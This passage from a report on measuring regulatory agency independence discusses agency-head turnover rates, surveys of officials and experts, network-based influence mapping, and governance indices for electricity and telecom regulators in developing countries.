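Hanretty and Koop found that refusals to reappoint were by far the most common kind of political replacement. In Britain, several regulators lost their posts this way about three years after Labour came to power in 1997, including Bridgeman, the head of the Office of Fair Trading. The *Financial Times* reported that some thought he was not up to the job, while others believed ministers wanted him out because he had refused to open politically inspired inquiries. Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, chairman of the competition authority, after he clashed with ministers over his action against former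 state-owned utilities.

These cases are hard to detect from dates. A head who serves a full five-year term and then loses the post for angering a minister adds the same five years to the agency's record as one who happily retires at the end of the term. Hanretty and Koop accept that many resignations and refusals to reappoint have nothing to do with low independence, and they offer the examples only to show how political pressure can affect the numbers.

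Agency heads also leave for better jobs, or because they are old. If such departures are equally common everywhere, they add noise to TOR but do not bias comparisons between agencies. But a telecommunications regulator's skills may be worth more to private firms than a food safety official's, in which case the telecommunications agency will look less independent than it is. Using TOR therefore requires assuming that the non-political causes of turnover are unrelated to the political ones, which Hanretty and Koop call a strong assumption.

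They defend it by comparing TOR with a measure by the political scientist Martino Maggetti, the percentage of heads who left before two-thirds of their term was over. The correlation was 0.67. It should have been weaker if TOR mainly reflected how long people in different countries like to stay in a job. TOR also had almost no correlation with national turnover rates among chief executives (−0.08), so national differences in how often bosses change do not seem to explain the results. This is reasonable evidence that TOR reflects early departures, but it is less clear that it reflects political ones, because Maggetti's measure also counts heads who leave early for other reasons, such as a job at a bank.

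Another objection is that TOR would just be measuring formal independence again if it simply followed the length of the term in the statute. Hanretty and Koop reply that they found many heads who left before their terms were up, and that few of the items in their measure of formal independence concern appointment and dismissal terms. The weak link between legal terms and actual turnover at central banks also weakens this objection.

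### When a head stays by obeying

A minister has no reason to dismiss a regulator who does what the minister wants. That regulator's agency would have a low TOR and a low VUL, and so get a high score for independence. Cukierman and colleagues saw the same problem at central banks. They thought the very low turnover in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom was probably due in part to subservient governors. But they also argued that a governor who outlasts several governments while keeping prices stable can build enough of a reputation to resist the next one.

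Hanretty and Koop looked for obedient survivors among the heads who had served for at least 12 years, three times the usual length of a parliament. There were only 26. Of these, 18 had led agencies with a VUL of zero, which the researchers took as a sign that they were unlikely to have been subservient. They then turned to biographies:

- Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, ran Denmark's environmental regulator from 1978 to 1990, for much of that time under governments led by the Conservatives.
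- Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the data, successfully opposed a Swedish government's plan to dam a river.
- Gordon Borrie led Britain's Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, many of them under the Conservatives, and later joined the House of Lords as a Labour peer.

The biographies are more convincing than the figure of 18. A VUL of zero can rule out a head who was loyal to one party and left with it, but not one who obeyed whichever party was in power, because that head would also survive every change of government. Paulsson's campaign against the dam is direct evidence of independence, but Borrie's peerage mostly shows that he was not a Conservative. The 26 heads checked are also only 8% of those in the data. The check doesn't cover obedient regulators who stayed for seven or eight years, who would also lower an agency's TOR.

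Recent work on central banks suggests that the problem is real. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, followed around 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populist rhetoric increased within a country, its central bank's legal independence tended to fall. Yet populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor before the legal term ended. Other studies have found that such governments put more pressure on central banks, which often give in, so Scheurer and colleagues suggest that populists may not need to dismiss anyone. Dismissal is also visible and can alarm investors, which gives a government that can get its way through criticism or threats good reason to avoid it. They therefore consider early departures a useful warning sign but too narrow a basis for monitoring independence.

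### When failure causes turnover

High turnover can also be innocent if agency heads were replaced for doing badly, which for central banks most obviously means high inflation. Cukierman and colleagues found that central banks with high turnover had high inflation. This suggests that weak governors let prices rise, but a government may also replace a governor because prices have risen.

Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, tested this with data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. A governor was more likely to lose the post in a given year if inflation was high. The risk also rose with elections, political instability and the share of the term already served. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, TOR no longer helped explain differences in inflation between countries. They concluded that TOR is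 a poor indicator of central bank independence. An earlier working paper, *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), had already found that the link often disappeared after allowing for other differences between countries, and that it appeared only when countries with very high inflation were included.

In *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010), the same three economists looked only at governors replaced before the end of their legal terms, and again found that political instability and elections made replacement more likely. Early departures therefore do have political causes, even if a count of all departures includes other departures too. In a 2023 survey, Central Banking's *EME governors more likely to leave role early*, central banks had an average of four governors over the previous 20 years, and only 1.1 left before the end of a term, so most of the departures in an ordinary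 turnover rate are probably routine.

One solution is to find out why each person left. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, did this for 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They first set aside the changes that followed normal procedures without any press reports of friction or favouritism. All three then separately read the news coverage of the remaining cases, and excluded departures they agreed were due to personal scandals. They classified 38% of the changes as politically motivated (48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies).

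Governors who left in politically motivated changes had served for 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. Political interference seems to shorten tenures, which supports the basic idea behind TOR. But news reports can also identify political departures that can't be detected from dates alone. Raghuram Rajan left the Reserve Bank of India in 2016 at the end of a three-year term. However, every governor for two decades had received a two-year extension, and Rajan had been facing public attacks for weeks. Bolhuis and colleagues counted his departure as political.

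They also found almost no correlation between a country's share of political changes and the legal independence of its central bank. Their method relies on judgement and on a press that reports friction between ministers and governors. It would be harder to apply to the heads of food safety regulators, whose departures get less coverage.

### Heads with ties to the opposition

Researchers can also separate political departures from routine ones by comparing heads whom the government has different reasons to want gone. Ennser-Jedenastik did this for about 300 heads of 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries who served between January 2000 and November 2013. He gathered the dates from more than 1,000 annual reports, along with press releases, decrees and newspapers. He left out Greece because he could not get reliable information on most of its agencies. If the agencies that publish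 least are also the least independent, the results will slightly overstate the regulators' independence.

He coded a head as having party ties if the person had, for example, held political office, stood for election, worked for party politicians or belonged to a party. He then checked for each year whether that party was in government or opposition. He counted every departure as a removal unless it resulted from death, illness, a term or age limit, or promotion to a higher office, so a head who left for a job in industry counted as removed, as in TOR.

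The study uses survival analysis, which doctors use to compare how long groups of patients live. One advantage over TOR is that it can properly include people still in office at the end of the study, since it is informative that they have lasted at least that long. The central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which those who are still in office leave at a given point in their tenure. In the type of model he used, the hazard for a head is

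h(t) = h₀(t) × α × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline risk that can change over time, α adjusts for the country, and x is a characteristic such as having ties to the opposition. Having that characteristic multiplies the risk by exp(β), the hazard ratio. If non-partisan heads leave at a rate of 5 per 100 a year and the hazard ratio for opposition ties is 2, heads with those ties leave at a rate of 10 per 100 a year.

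In the simplest model, the hazard ratio for opposition ties was 1.54, but it shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.27 after Ennser-Jedenastik controlled for factors such as sector and the rule of law. The pattern became clear only when he let the effect vary with the agency's formal independence and with time in office. He measured formal independence with the part of Gilardi's index that covers the agency's head, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and the average score was 39.

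| Years after appointment | Hazard ratio for opposition ties at average independence | Independence score below which the penalty is significant | Heads with opposition ties below that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 49 | 32 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 46 | 25 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 41 | 15 |
| 4 | Not significant | 30 | 5 |

One year after appointment, the head of an average agency was leaving at 3.8 times the rate of a non-partisan head if they had ties to an opposition party. In highly independent agencies, opposition ties did not detectably raise the rate. Heads with ties to a governing party were no less likely to leave than non-partisans, so governments seem to have been removing opponents rather than protecting allies.

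Removal protection counts for more in the thresholds than in Gilardi's full index. The invented energy regulator whose law scored 0.71 overall scores about 55 on the items for its head, above every threshold in the table. Removing the fixed term and letting the minister dismiss the head and board at will lowers the full score only to 0.63, but it lowers the score for the head to about 33. At that level, a head with opposition ties would face the penalty for the first three years.

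Only 32 heads with opposition ties were in the group to which the penalty applied after one year, and only five after four years, so a few unusual careers could change the estimates noticeably. The lack of a significant penalty at highly independent agencies also does not prove that there was none.

Ennser-Jedenastik considers other explanations for the pattern. He had no measure of how well each head performed, and political appointees may perform worse. But that should hurt appointees from governing parties as much as those from the opposition, and it did not. Crises such as food scandals may also end careers, and he could not test for them systematically. Politicians might also both grant more independence and remove fewer opponents in policy areas where they agree, but he found that the level of conflict did not explain turnover.

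The penalty may fade because governments learn that a head from the other side is competent. Ennser-Jedenastik also suggests that such heads may avoid acting in a partisan way because they know their jobs are at risk. That could mean deciding cases on their merits or anticipating what the minister wants. A head who survives by anticipating what the minister wants is not independent under Hanretty and Koop's definition.

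Among agency heads in general, those in agencies with more formal independence were, surprisingly, more likely to leave at first. The difference was no longer significant after 2.8 years, and after 6.5 years they were significantly less likely to leave than heads of less independent agencies. Ennser-Jedenastik tentatively explains the early risk by suggesting that powerful independent agencies attract more attention from politicians and the press.

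The later safety may arise partly because ministers force out the heads they most dislike in the first few years, leaving a larger share they can tolerate. The part of the index he used also gives higher scores for longer terms, so heads of high-scoring agencies may face fewer decisions about reappointment. Under either explanation, legal protection seems to help agency heads in general least in the first years of a term, even though that is when it most helps those with ties to the opposition.

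## Surveys of experts, staff and outsiders, and their biases

Researchers have asked people who work in regulatory agencies or deal with them about influence that cannot be inferred from the dates on which agency heads leave. These people may know whether a minister telephones the regulator before a ruling, whether staff clear drafts informally with the ministry, or whether a board drops a proposal because it expects ministers to object.

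Surveys miss influence that respondents don't recognise or aren't willing to admit. An official will probably remember a call from the minister's office, but board members who defer to ministers without being asked may think of their caution as good judgement.

### Scoring law and practice on the same dimensions

*Measuring independence* (Irion and Ledger, 2013) describes a tool that came out of INDIREG, a study of media regulators for the European Commission. An assessor answers 42 questions about the law and 36 about practice, with both sets grouped under the same five dimensions. The questions about past events cover the previous five years.

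| Dimension | A question about the law | A question about practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status and powers | Can anyone except a court overturn the regulator's decisions? | Has anyone except a court done so? |
| Financial autonomy | Who decides the budget? | Has the budget been stable? |
| Autonomy of decision-makers | On what grounds can board members lose their posts? | Have any resigned early because of political pressure? |
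| Knowledge | Must board members have professional expertise? | Do they have it? |
| Accountability and transparency | Must the regulator publish its decisions? | Does it publish them, with reasons? |

Each answer gets a score from 0 (a likely route for outside influence) to 1 (a strong safeguard). The designers gave every question a low, medium or high weight, so that the questions on each dimension are worth 100 points in total. If questions worth 20 points don't apply to a regulator and it earns 60 of the remaining 80, its score on that dimension is 60/80, or 0.75. A chart with five axes shows law and practice as two overlapping outlines, so any gap between them is easy to see.

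The study team tried the tool in eight countries, including Italy, Hungary and Britain. They answered the questions with a local expert in each country, then interviewed three or four more experts about any notable results. In most cases the law scored higher than practice, but some regulators acted more independently than their legal framework suggested.

The interviews mattered because the tool measures the risk of influence, and that influence may never occur. A minister appoints the board of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, so its decision-makers scored as exposed to influence. The experts saw no real problem, because British ministers follow rules meant to make public appointments fair and merit-based. Irion and Ledger therefore treat a low score as a reason to look more closely at a regulator, not as a final judgement on it.

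INDIREG's questions about resignations and dismissals cover why people left, which the turnover rate doesn't show. But most of its questions about political pressure concern visible incidents, such as a dismissal, an instruction or an overturned decision. A regulator that always gave in to politicians before they intervened would have no such incidents to report, and could score very well.

### Mapping influence in Swiss telecommunications

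In *A social network-based approach to assess de facto independence of regulatory agencies*, Ingold, Varone and Stokman (2013) asked organisations in the Swiss telecommunications sector who influenced whom, rather than asking about incidents. They identified 38 organisations, sent questionnaires to 31 and got 25 back. Each respondent listed the organisations that affected its decisions, those whose decisions it affected, and the three most important in the sector. An organisation's reputation score is the share of respondents who listed it among the three most important.

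The researchers explain their calculation with an example. A regulator has a reputation of 0.8, and three organisations with reputations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 influence its decisions. The four scores add up to 2.1, so the regulator has 0.8/2.1, or 0.38, of the influence over its own decisions. The other three have the remaining 0.62, which is the constraint on the regulator. The same method gives the regulator's share of the influence over every other organisation's decisions. These shares add up to 0.75, which is the regulator's impact. Its net independence is impact minus constraint, or 0.13.

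The results for the Swiss regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (ComCom), were as follows:

| Group | Constraint on ComCom | ComCom's impact on the group | Net independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected authorities | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Telecommunications companies | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Other regulators and courts | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.84 | 1.38 | 0.54 |

The other regulators and courts are the most useful addition, since neither Gilardi's index nor departure dates would show their influence. ComCom clearly favoured a merger between two operators, Sunrise and Orange, but the competition authority rejected it. The respondents also considered parliament's telecommunications committees more important than the cabinet, which suggests that a study of ministers alone would miss some of the political influence on a regulator.

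The net score is harder to interpret because it again mixes independence with power, a confusion Hanretty and Koop had criticised. ComCom scores well against the companies mainly because it regulates all of them and so affects their decisions. Measured by constraint alone, which is closer to this report's definition of independence, the companies had as much influence over ComCom as the politicians did.

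ComCom also scored 0.54 on Gilardi's index of formal independence, but this is a coincidence. Gilardi's scores run from 0 to 1, while net independence can be negative or well above 1, so the matching figures don't show that ComCom was as independent in practice as in law.

### What American federal executives report

Much larger surveys of political influence come from the United States. Devins and Lewis used two in *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023), both run with colleagues, in 2014 under President Obama and in 2020 under President Trump. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, the respondents were 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives. They rated how much influence various groups had over their agency's policy decisions, from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal).

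On average, executives in independent agencies rated the White House's influence at 1.82 in 2014 and 2.19 in 2020, or roughly "some". Those in ordinary executive agencies rated it at 2.93 and 3.05, or "a good bit". Congressional committees also had slightly less influence over independent agencies.

These answers suggest that the legal protections work, but respondents in independent agencies rated the influence of political appointees at about 3.1, as high as in executive agencies. In the major commissions, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the rating was about 3.4. Devins and Lewis conclude that presidents influence independent agencies mainly through the people they appoint. Selin had suggested something similar.

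The ratings fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because executives reported how much influence appointees had but not whose wishes the appointees followed. A commissioner chosen by the previous president is also a political appointee, and may use that influence to resist the current president.

The 2020 survey also included a question about how much the agency's policy agenda had changed after the presidential transition, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.95 for executive agencies, 1.67 for major commissions and 1.23 for smaller independent agencies. The difference between executive agencies and major commissions was not statistically significant. Devins and Lewis infer that independence doesn't keep policy stable on issues that divide the parties. They cite the Federal Communications Commission, which reversed its position on net neutrality under Trump. The example is clear,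 but the averages are weaker evidence because the survey covered only 12 major commissions, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Independent agencies also seemed to get less support from politicians. Executives rated how much effort the White House made to ensure that their agency had what it needed, again from 0 to 4. The average was 1.6 in executive agencies and 0.83 in independent ones. Congress made less effort for independent agencies too. Presidents may have little reason to support an agency they can't direct.

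Devins has since put more weight on politics, arguing in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* (2026) that the give-and-take between president, Congress and agencies matters more than the statute's design or Supreme Court rulings on removal.

### Questionnaires to the regulators themselves

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries to gauge their independence in practice. Of these, 88% received their budget one year at a time. The executive appointed the head of most of the regulators, and parliament appointed the head of 15%. Only eight regulators used a search committee to find a new chair. More than half did not restrict the jobs that professional staff could hold before or after working there, which makes it easy to move between the regulator and the industry.

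These answers show where pressure could enter, but not how often it does. A government could use a yearly budget to punish a regulator, but many governments may never do so. It can also be unclear whether an arrangement helps or harms independence. For example, a quarter of the regulators received a formal statement of what the government expected from them. The OECD considers such statements useful for clarifying roles, but a regulator could also read one as a list of instructions.

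Researchers have recently taken more care to separate legal duties from practice. Maman, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *A new measurement model and database of the democratic qualities*, coded both for 49 regulatory bodies in nine countries, covering food safety, data protection and finance. Their database measures four democratic qualities: transparency, accountability, participation by outsiders, and inclusiveness, meaning how well different social groups are represented. It does not measure actual independence, because the team took its data on independence, a related variable, from legal rules on matters such as terms, appointment and dismissal.

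The team's 2022 conference paper, *Assessing the Democratic Deficit of Regulatory Authorities*, explains how they collected the data. Coders read legislation to find the legal duties and checked agencies' websites to see what they published. For most of the questions about participation and accountability in practice, the team had to ask officials. They then weighted the items using a latent trait model, as Hanretty and Koop had done.

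In the 2022 data, most of the democratic qualities had no clear relationship with a combined score for formal independence and control over the agency's own management. The more independent bodies tended to be somewhat more transparent in practice, which is some evidence against the fear that an agency protected from politicians will become secretive, but 49 bodies in three sectors are too few to settle the matter. According to a summary of the published article, *Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies*, scores for law and practice often differed significantly, so the gap between the two is not peculiar to independence.

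The same survey answer can mean different things depending on what the survey is meant to measure. For example, the team asked officials how often the agency's head met the parent ministry, with options from "never" to more than six times a year, and treated frequent meetings as a sign of accountability. A researcher studying independence might take the same meetings as a sign that the ministry was influencing decisions. The frequency of meetings isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right without knowing what was discussed.

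### Who answers, and why they might be wrong

Officials may overstate their agency's independence, because admitting to interference reflects badly on them. They may also have a use for the results. In March 2013, 16 European media regulators answered a follow-up survey about INDIREG. Twelve had applied its tool to themselves, and several had cited the study's results to defend themselves against possible future interference. None knew of an outsider who had applied the tool to a regulator. Irion and Ledger recommend that a panel of people with different interests apply it together.

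Another remedy is to have officials rate agencies other than their own. Devins and Lewis did this to measure the skill of each agency's workforce. Executives each rated five to eight agencies that they worked with or were likely to know, which produced 15,163 ratings. A statistical model then corrected for some people rating more harshly than others. But executives still answered the questions about White House influence for their own agency. Outsiders can judge the quality of an agency's work fairly well, but they are less likely to know about private contact with its chair.

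Ingold and colleagues checked for exaggeration by asking both sides about each relationship. If a regulator reports that it influences a company, the company's answers should confirm it. The researchers still consider people's tendency to overstate or understate their own influence a major challenge, and they recommend comparing the answers with documents and the regulator's decisions.

Outside experts have less reason to defend an agency, but they may not know what happens inside it. An expert who has to guess may assume that the agency follows its statute, or may mark it down because the country has a reputation for political interference. INDIREG reduces guessing by asking about specific events, and the extra interviews in the pilot countries let other experts correct mistakes. The scores for law and practice rarely matched completely, so the assessors were not simply copying the statute,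 but they could still have been relying on national reputations. Comparing agencies within one country, as the American surveys do, removes that problem.

Respondents' party loyalties could also bias their answers, since an official who dislikes the president may be quicker to see interference. The two American surveys allow a simple check, because one took place under a Democrat and the other under a Republican. Both times, executives in independent agencies reported less White House influence than those in executive agencies. *Inside the administrative state*, an earlier survey of officials about White House involvement, found no substantial difference between the answers of people who had served under different presidents. Neither check would detect a bias that officials of both parties share. About 90% of the respondents in 2014 and 2020 were career executives, who may resent political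 direction from either party.

Fear is a more serious problem where the government punishes critics, so staff at the agencies under the most pressure may report the least pressure. Researchers usually try to reassure respondents. The questionnaire for the *2020 Survey on the Future of Government Service* (2023), for example, told executives that taking part was voluntary and that their decision would not be held against them. Such a promise does little to reassure someone who doesn't trust the people who might see the answers. Researchers can also survey outsiders who deal with the agency, as was done with interest groups in Central Europe.

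A government can also stop surveying its own staff. The news report *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026) quotes an official of the US personnel office who said its annual survey of federal staff was only paused. But an anonymous source told the reporters that the White House had ordered the office to cancel it. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan organisation that had also helped with the surveys of 2014 and 2020, ran its own survey in late 2025. Independent surveys are therefore a useful safeguard, although officials may be less willing to answer them.

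### Missing answers and different meanings

Only 24% of the executives the American researchers contacted took part in 2014, and 11% in 2020. The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *Survey on the Future of Government Service* (2015) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the 2014 survey. That figure covers chance variation in sampling, but not the possibility that people who had experienced interference were more eager to reply, or more afraid to. Devins and Lewis weighted the answers to make the respondents resemble the whole group of executives, but weighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers know about.

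Missing agencies can distort comparisons of workforce skill ratings over time. In 2014 independent agencies averaged −0.45 and executive agencies −0.02, on a scale where higher is better. In 2020 independent agencies appeared to be ahead, at 0.30 against 0.08. But fewer people replied in 2020, and some agencies dropped out of the data. Devins and Lewis found that the missing independent agencies had averaged −0.75 in 2014, and the missing executive agencies −0.09. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore came from losing low-scoring independent agencies.

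Maman and colleagues had a similar problem because only 23 agencies answered their questions about practice. As a result, the 2022 data on participation and accountability were complete for about half the sample. Many of the other agencies received a score of zero, which was also the average on the scale, so a reader who didn't know this could mistake an agency that never replied for a typical one.

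Even people who answer honestly may understand a question differently. For example, four telecommunications companies appeared to influence ComCom's decisions. When the researchers asked why, ComCom's secretary general explained that the regulator responded to how companies behaved in the market, not to their opinions, as any competent regulator does. Without the interview, the researchers might have mistaken ordinary regulation for industry capture.

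Answers to the same question can be even less comparable between countries. A regulator in one country may call itself independent because no minister gives it orders, while a regulator in another may think independence also requires control of its own budget. INDIREG and Maman and colleagues deal with this by asking about particular practices and having people who know the country collect the information. The American researchers faced a smaller version of the problem, since an official at the Food and Drug Administration might take "your agency" to mean the whole health department. They had each respondent choose an exact workplace from a list and put its name into the questions.

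Hanretty and Koop needed a measure of the rule of law for their study of European regulators. They decided against the one from Freedom House, an organisation that rates political freedom, partly because they didn't know whether respondents in different countries had interpreted its questions similarly. When they later repeated the analysis with the Freedom House measure, they got much the same results. The problem turned out not to matter in this case, but they could only find that out because they had another measure to compare it with.

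### Do surveys and turnover agree?

Hardly anyone seems to have tested whether the heads of regulators that surveys rate as independent also stay in office longer. Hanretty and Koop's comparison of turnover with Maggetti's measure of early exits doesn't answer the question, because both measures are based on the dates when people left. Maggetti's broader study of 16 agencies isn't a clean test either, because political vulnerability is one of his indicators of independence.

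INDIREG would have the same difficulty. Its questions about practice include resignations and dismissals, so its scores would agree somewhat with turnover even if the other answers were unrelated to it. A fair test would leave those questions out and compare the remaining answers with turnover among the same agencies' heads. It would also need to cover more than INDIREG's five years, because many agencies will have had only one change of head in that time.

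Surveys are most useful for finding agencies whose heads keep their posts by obeying ministers, because the dates when heads take and leave office don't show this deference. If the two measures agreed perfectly, the survey would probably be missing it too.

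## Assessing electricity and telecom regulators in developing countries

Political scientists designed most measures of regulators' independence for Western Europe or the United States. Development banks and economists have built others for developing countries, mainly to assess electricity and telecom regulators. These countries needed private money for power plants and telephone networks, and investors wanted to know whether a regulator could stop the government from cutting tariffs after they had invested.

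### Assurances for investors

The economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller studied telecommunications regulation in several countries in the 1990s. They argued that companies will invest if something reliably restrains the government from acting arbitrarily, and that an independent agency is only one possible restraint. In Jamaica, for example, the telephone company's licence guaranteed it a rate of return, and the company could ask the courts to enforce the licence as a contract.

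In the *Handbook for Evaluating Infrastructure Regulatory Systems*, published by the World Bank in 2006, Brown, Stern and colleagues counted more than 200 infrastructure regulators that governments had set up in the previous 15 years. They also found considerable evidence that the new regulatory systems had often disappointed both investors and consumers.

The handbook gives evaluators questionnaires and interview guides for investigating a country's regulatory system. It covers governance, including the regulator's independence, transparency and accountability, and the substance of regulation, such as tariff levels and the terms on which customers can use the network. Evaluators can do a quick, mid-level or in-depth assessment, depending on how much time they have.

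### Law and practice in Latin America

In *Assessing the governance of electricity regulatory agencies*, Andres, Guasch and colleagues built an index for Latin America and the Caribbean. They sent a 97-question survey to the region's electricity regulators and got answers from 43 agencies, which covered more than 90% of the region's electricity consumers. They scored each agency's autonomy, transparency and accountability twice, once for the rules (formal governance) and once for what the agency does (informal governance). The index is the average of these six scores and a seventh for tools, such as audits and procedures for revising tariffs.

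An agency head's term of office can be measured formally, by the number of years the law sets, or practically, by how long recent heads stayed. Unan (2016), in *A Comparative Analysis on Regulatory Independence*, describes how Montoya and Trillas combined the two in their measure of telecom regulators' independence, correcting the legal term using the time regulators had actually served.

For 40 of the Latin American electricity agencies, Andres, Guasch and Lopez Azumendi (2008), in *Regulatory Governance and Sector Performance*, report these averages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

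| Aspect of governance | Formal score | Informal score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Transparency | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Accountability | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The agencies scored about the same in practice as in law on autonomy, and much higher in practice on accountability. This is weak evidence that they were as independent in practice as in law, because they answered the survey themselves and the practical questions may have been easier to score well on. The autonomy score also includes how much power an agency has over the electricity sector, so it mixes independence with power, as Gilardi's index does.

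Unlike Gilardi's index, the Latin American one gives points to an agency that has to answer to parliament. Andres and his co-authors took the American independent commission as their model, and they saw parliamentary oversight as a useful check on ministries with a history of interfering in utilities.

Trinidad and Tobago scored highest of the 19 countries, at 0.88, and Chile and Honduras scored lowest, at 0.56. Chile had created its National Energy Commission in 1978, before any other country in the region had an electricity regulator, but the commission had no autonomy from its ministry. A low score means a country's arrangements are far from the American model. If Levy and Spiller are right, investors may still feel safe in a low-scoring country as long as something else restrains the government.

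### Good rules and unreliable power in Africa

The African Development Bank launched its Electricity Regulatory Index in 2018. The index has three parts (Africa Energy Portal, 2025). Regulatory governance covers laws and institutions, regulatory substance covers how the regulator applies them, and regulatory outcomes covers the effects on utilities and consumers. The parts roughly match the steps from statute to behaviour to results that Hanretty and Koop described. The index draws on nearly 270 questions.

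Kenya and Senegal came first among 43 countries in the 2024 edition, which the African Development Bank (2025) released in June 2025, ahead of Uganda, Liberia and Niger. Both scored 0.892 out of 1, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Kenya, Senegal top Africa electricity regulatory performance rankings* (2025). The average for the continent was 0.495 in 2022, up from 0.456 in 2021, according to the World Bank (2022).

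Nigeria had the seventh-highest score for regulatory governance in 2024 (0.897), but allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores Well On Electricity Reform Rankings* reports that Nigerians still do not have consistent, affordable and reliable power. A regulator can follow every procedure in its statute while the companies it oversees lack the money to maintain their networks.

The separate scores are more informative than the total, which combines governance with outcomes. A country can rise in the rankings because its service improved for reasons unrelated to the regulator. Mshana (2025), in *From Reform to Results*, considers the 2024 edition a sign that reform is beginning to deliver results, but to test whether governance improves service, a researcher would have to track the two separately over several years.

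The World Bank has applied a similar index to countries around the world, though without the part on outcomes. *Global Electricity Regulatory Index (GERI) 2022* (Rana, Ngulube and Foster, 2022) reports average scores of 65% for governance and 54% for substance. Within governance, the average was only 35% for formal independence from government and 59% for financial independence, according to the World Bank's *How solid are regulatory frameworks for the power sector in developing countries*. A country can therefore score fairly well on governance while its regulator remains exposed to pressure from ministers.

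The 35% is less than half the Latin American average of 0.78 for formal autonomy. Differences in countries, years and definitions may each partly explain the gap. The Latin American score also counts managerial freedom and regulatory powers. Scores from different indices are not necessarily comparable, even if they have similar names.

### Do higher scores mean better service?

Using data from 1980 to 2001, John Cubbin and Jon Stern compared 28 developing countries and found that those with better regulatory governance had more electricity generating capacity per person. Andres and colleagues thought this kind of research was too narrow because it used a single measure of performance and looked mainly at formal rules.

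In telecommunications, Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied the prices that dominant companies in the European Union charged competitors to connect to their networks. Prices were higher where the state owned more of the company, but less so where the regulator was more independent. This fits the worry that governments favour companies they own. But Unan notes that Edwards and Waverman's index of independence includes the regulator's power over connection prices, so some of the effect of independence may come from the power to lower prices rather than from freedom from politicians.

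Andres and colleagues had much more detailed data on performance. They used annual figures for 216 electricity companies in Latin America and the Caribbean, and compared each company before and after its country or state had a regulator. In simplified form, their model is

ln yᵢₜ = β₁Tᵢₜ + β₂Pᵢₜ + δRᵢₜ + φᵢ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is a measure of company *i*'s performance in year *t*, such as the number of customers per employee. T and P allow for changes during and after privatisation, and φᵢ allows for permanent differences between companies, such as geography. R is 1 if a regulator existed and 0 if not. Because the model uses logarithms, a regulator is associated with a change of e^δ − 1 in performance. For customers per employee δ was 0.177, which means an increase of 19.4%.

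Power cuts were also 17% less frequent and 19% shorter where a regulator existed, and operating costs per customer were 32% lower. Household tariffs were higher, and companies recovered more of their costs.

Some of these improvements might have happened anyway. If a company's power cuts were already becoming rarer each year, they would be rarer after the regulator arrived even if it did nothing. The researchers allowed for each company's own trend when they studied productivity and the share of households with electricity, but not when they studied power cuts or costs. With these trends included, a regulator was associated with an increase of only 0.4% in the share of households connected.

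They then replaced R with the agency's score on their governance index. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 9% higher productivity and with power cuts that were about 8% shorter and less frequent. They concluded that both the existence of a regulator and the quality of its governance matter.

The figures give little support to that conclusion. The standard deviation used was 0.343, but the agencies' scores ranged only from 0.474 to 0.889, and numbers in that range cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.21. The calculation must include zeros for years when no regulator existed, so most of the variation is between having a regulator and not having one.

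The estimates also suggest that the governance score mostly captures whether a regulator exists at all. For customers per employee, the coefficient on the score was 0.236. Multiplied by the average agency's score of 0.707, this gives 0.167, close to the 0.177 estimated for the existence of a regulator. Among existing agencies, the standard deviation of the score was only 0.105, which would correspond to a productivity difference of about 2.5%. Even that figure assumes that a given difference in score has the same effect between a poor agency and a good one as between no agency and a poor one.

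The researchers also combined the scores statistically into three groups: informal practices and tools, formal transparency and accountability, and formal autonomy together with power over tariffs. Informal practices had the least influence, significantly affecting only three of 11 outcomes. This is surprising if actual behaviour matters more than the statute. The researchers suggest that some agencies may develop good practices to make up for weak rules, which would hide the benefit of those practices. Errors in how agencies reported their own conduct could also have hidden it.

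Reverse causation is another problem, because better service may lead to better governance scores. An agency in a prosperous electricity sector can hire skilled staff and publish better reports. Andres and his co-authors measured governance only once and assumed it had not changed since the agency began, so they could not tell whether governance or service improved first. A government determined to repair its electricity sector may also create a regulator while reforming subsidies or building power plants. The model controls for privatisation, but not for every other reform in the same programme.

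A later paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Institutional Governance and Performance in the Electricity Sector in Latin America* (2018), found no correlation between countries' overall governance and either access to electricity or its affordability. Both studies may be right, because a well-run regulator could make companies more efficient by letting them charge prices that cover their costs, without making electricity cheaper for poor households.

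### Telecom regulators in middle-income countries

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sends questionnaires to national telecom regulators and publishes the answers in a database called ICT Eye. Among other things, the database records whether a regulator can make decisions autonomously, who approves its budget and who can overturn its decisions.

Unan used these answers, checked against laws and decrees, to score the formal independence of 36 telecom regulators on a version of Gilardi's index. All but two of the countries had been middle-income when they created their regulator. The scores varied widely, from 5 to 95 out of 100, with an average of 64. Unan then looked for characteristics of the countries that could explain the differences:

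| Difference between countries | Associated difference in formal independence |
|---|---|
| One point less free on a seven-point scale of political rights | 5.8 points lower |
| State owns all of the main telephone company instead of none | 20 points lower |
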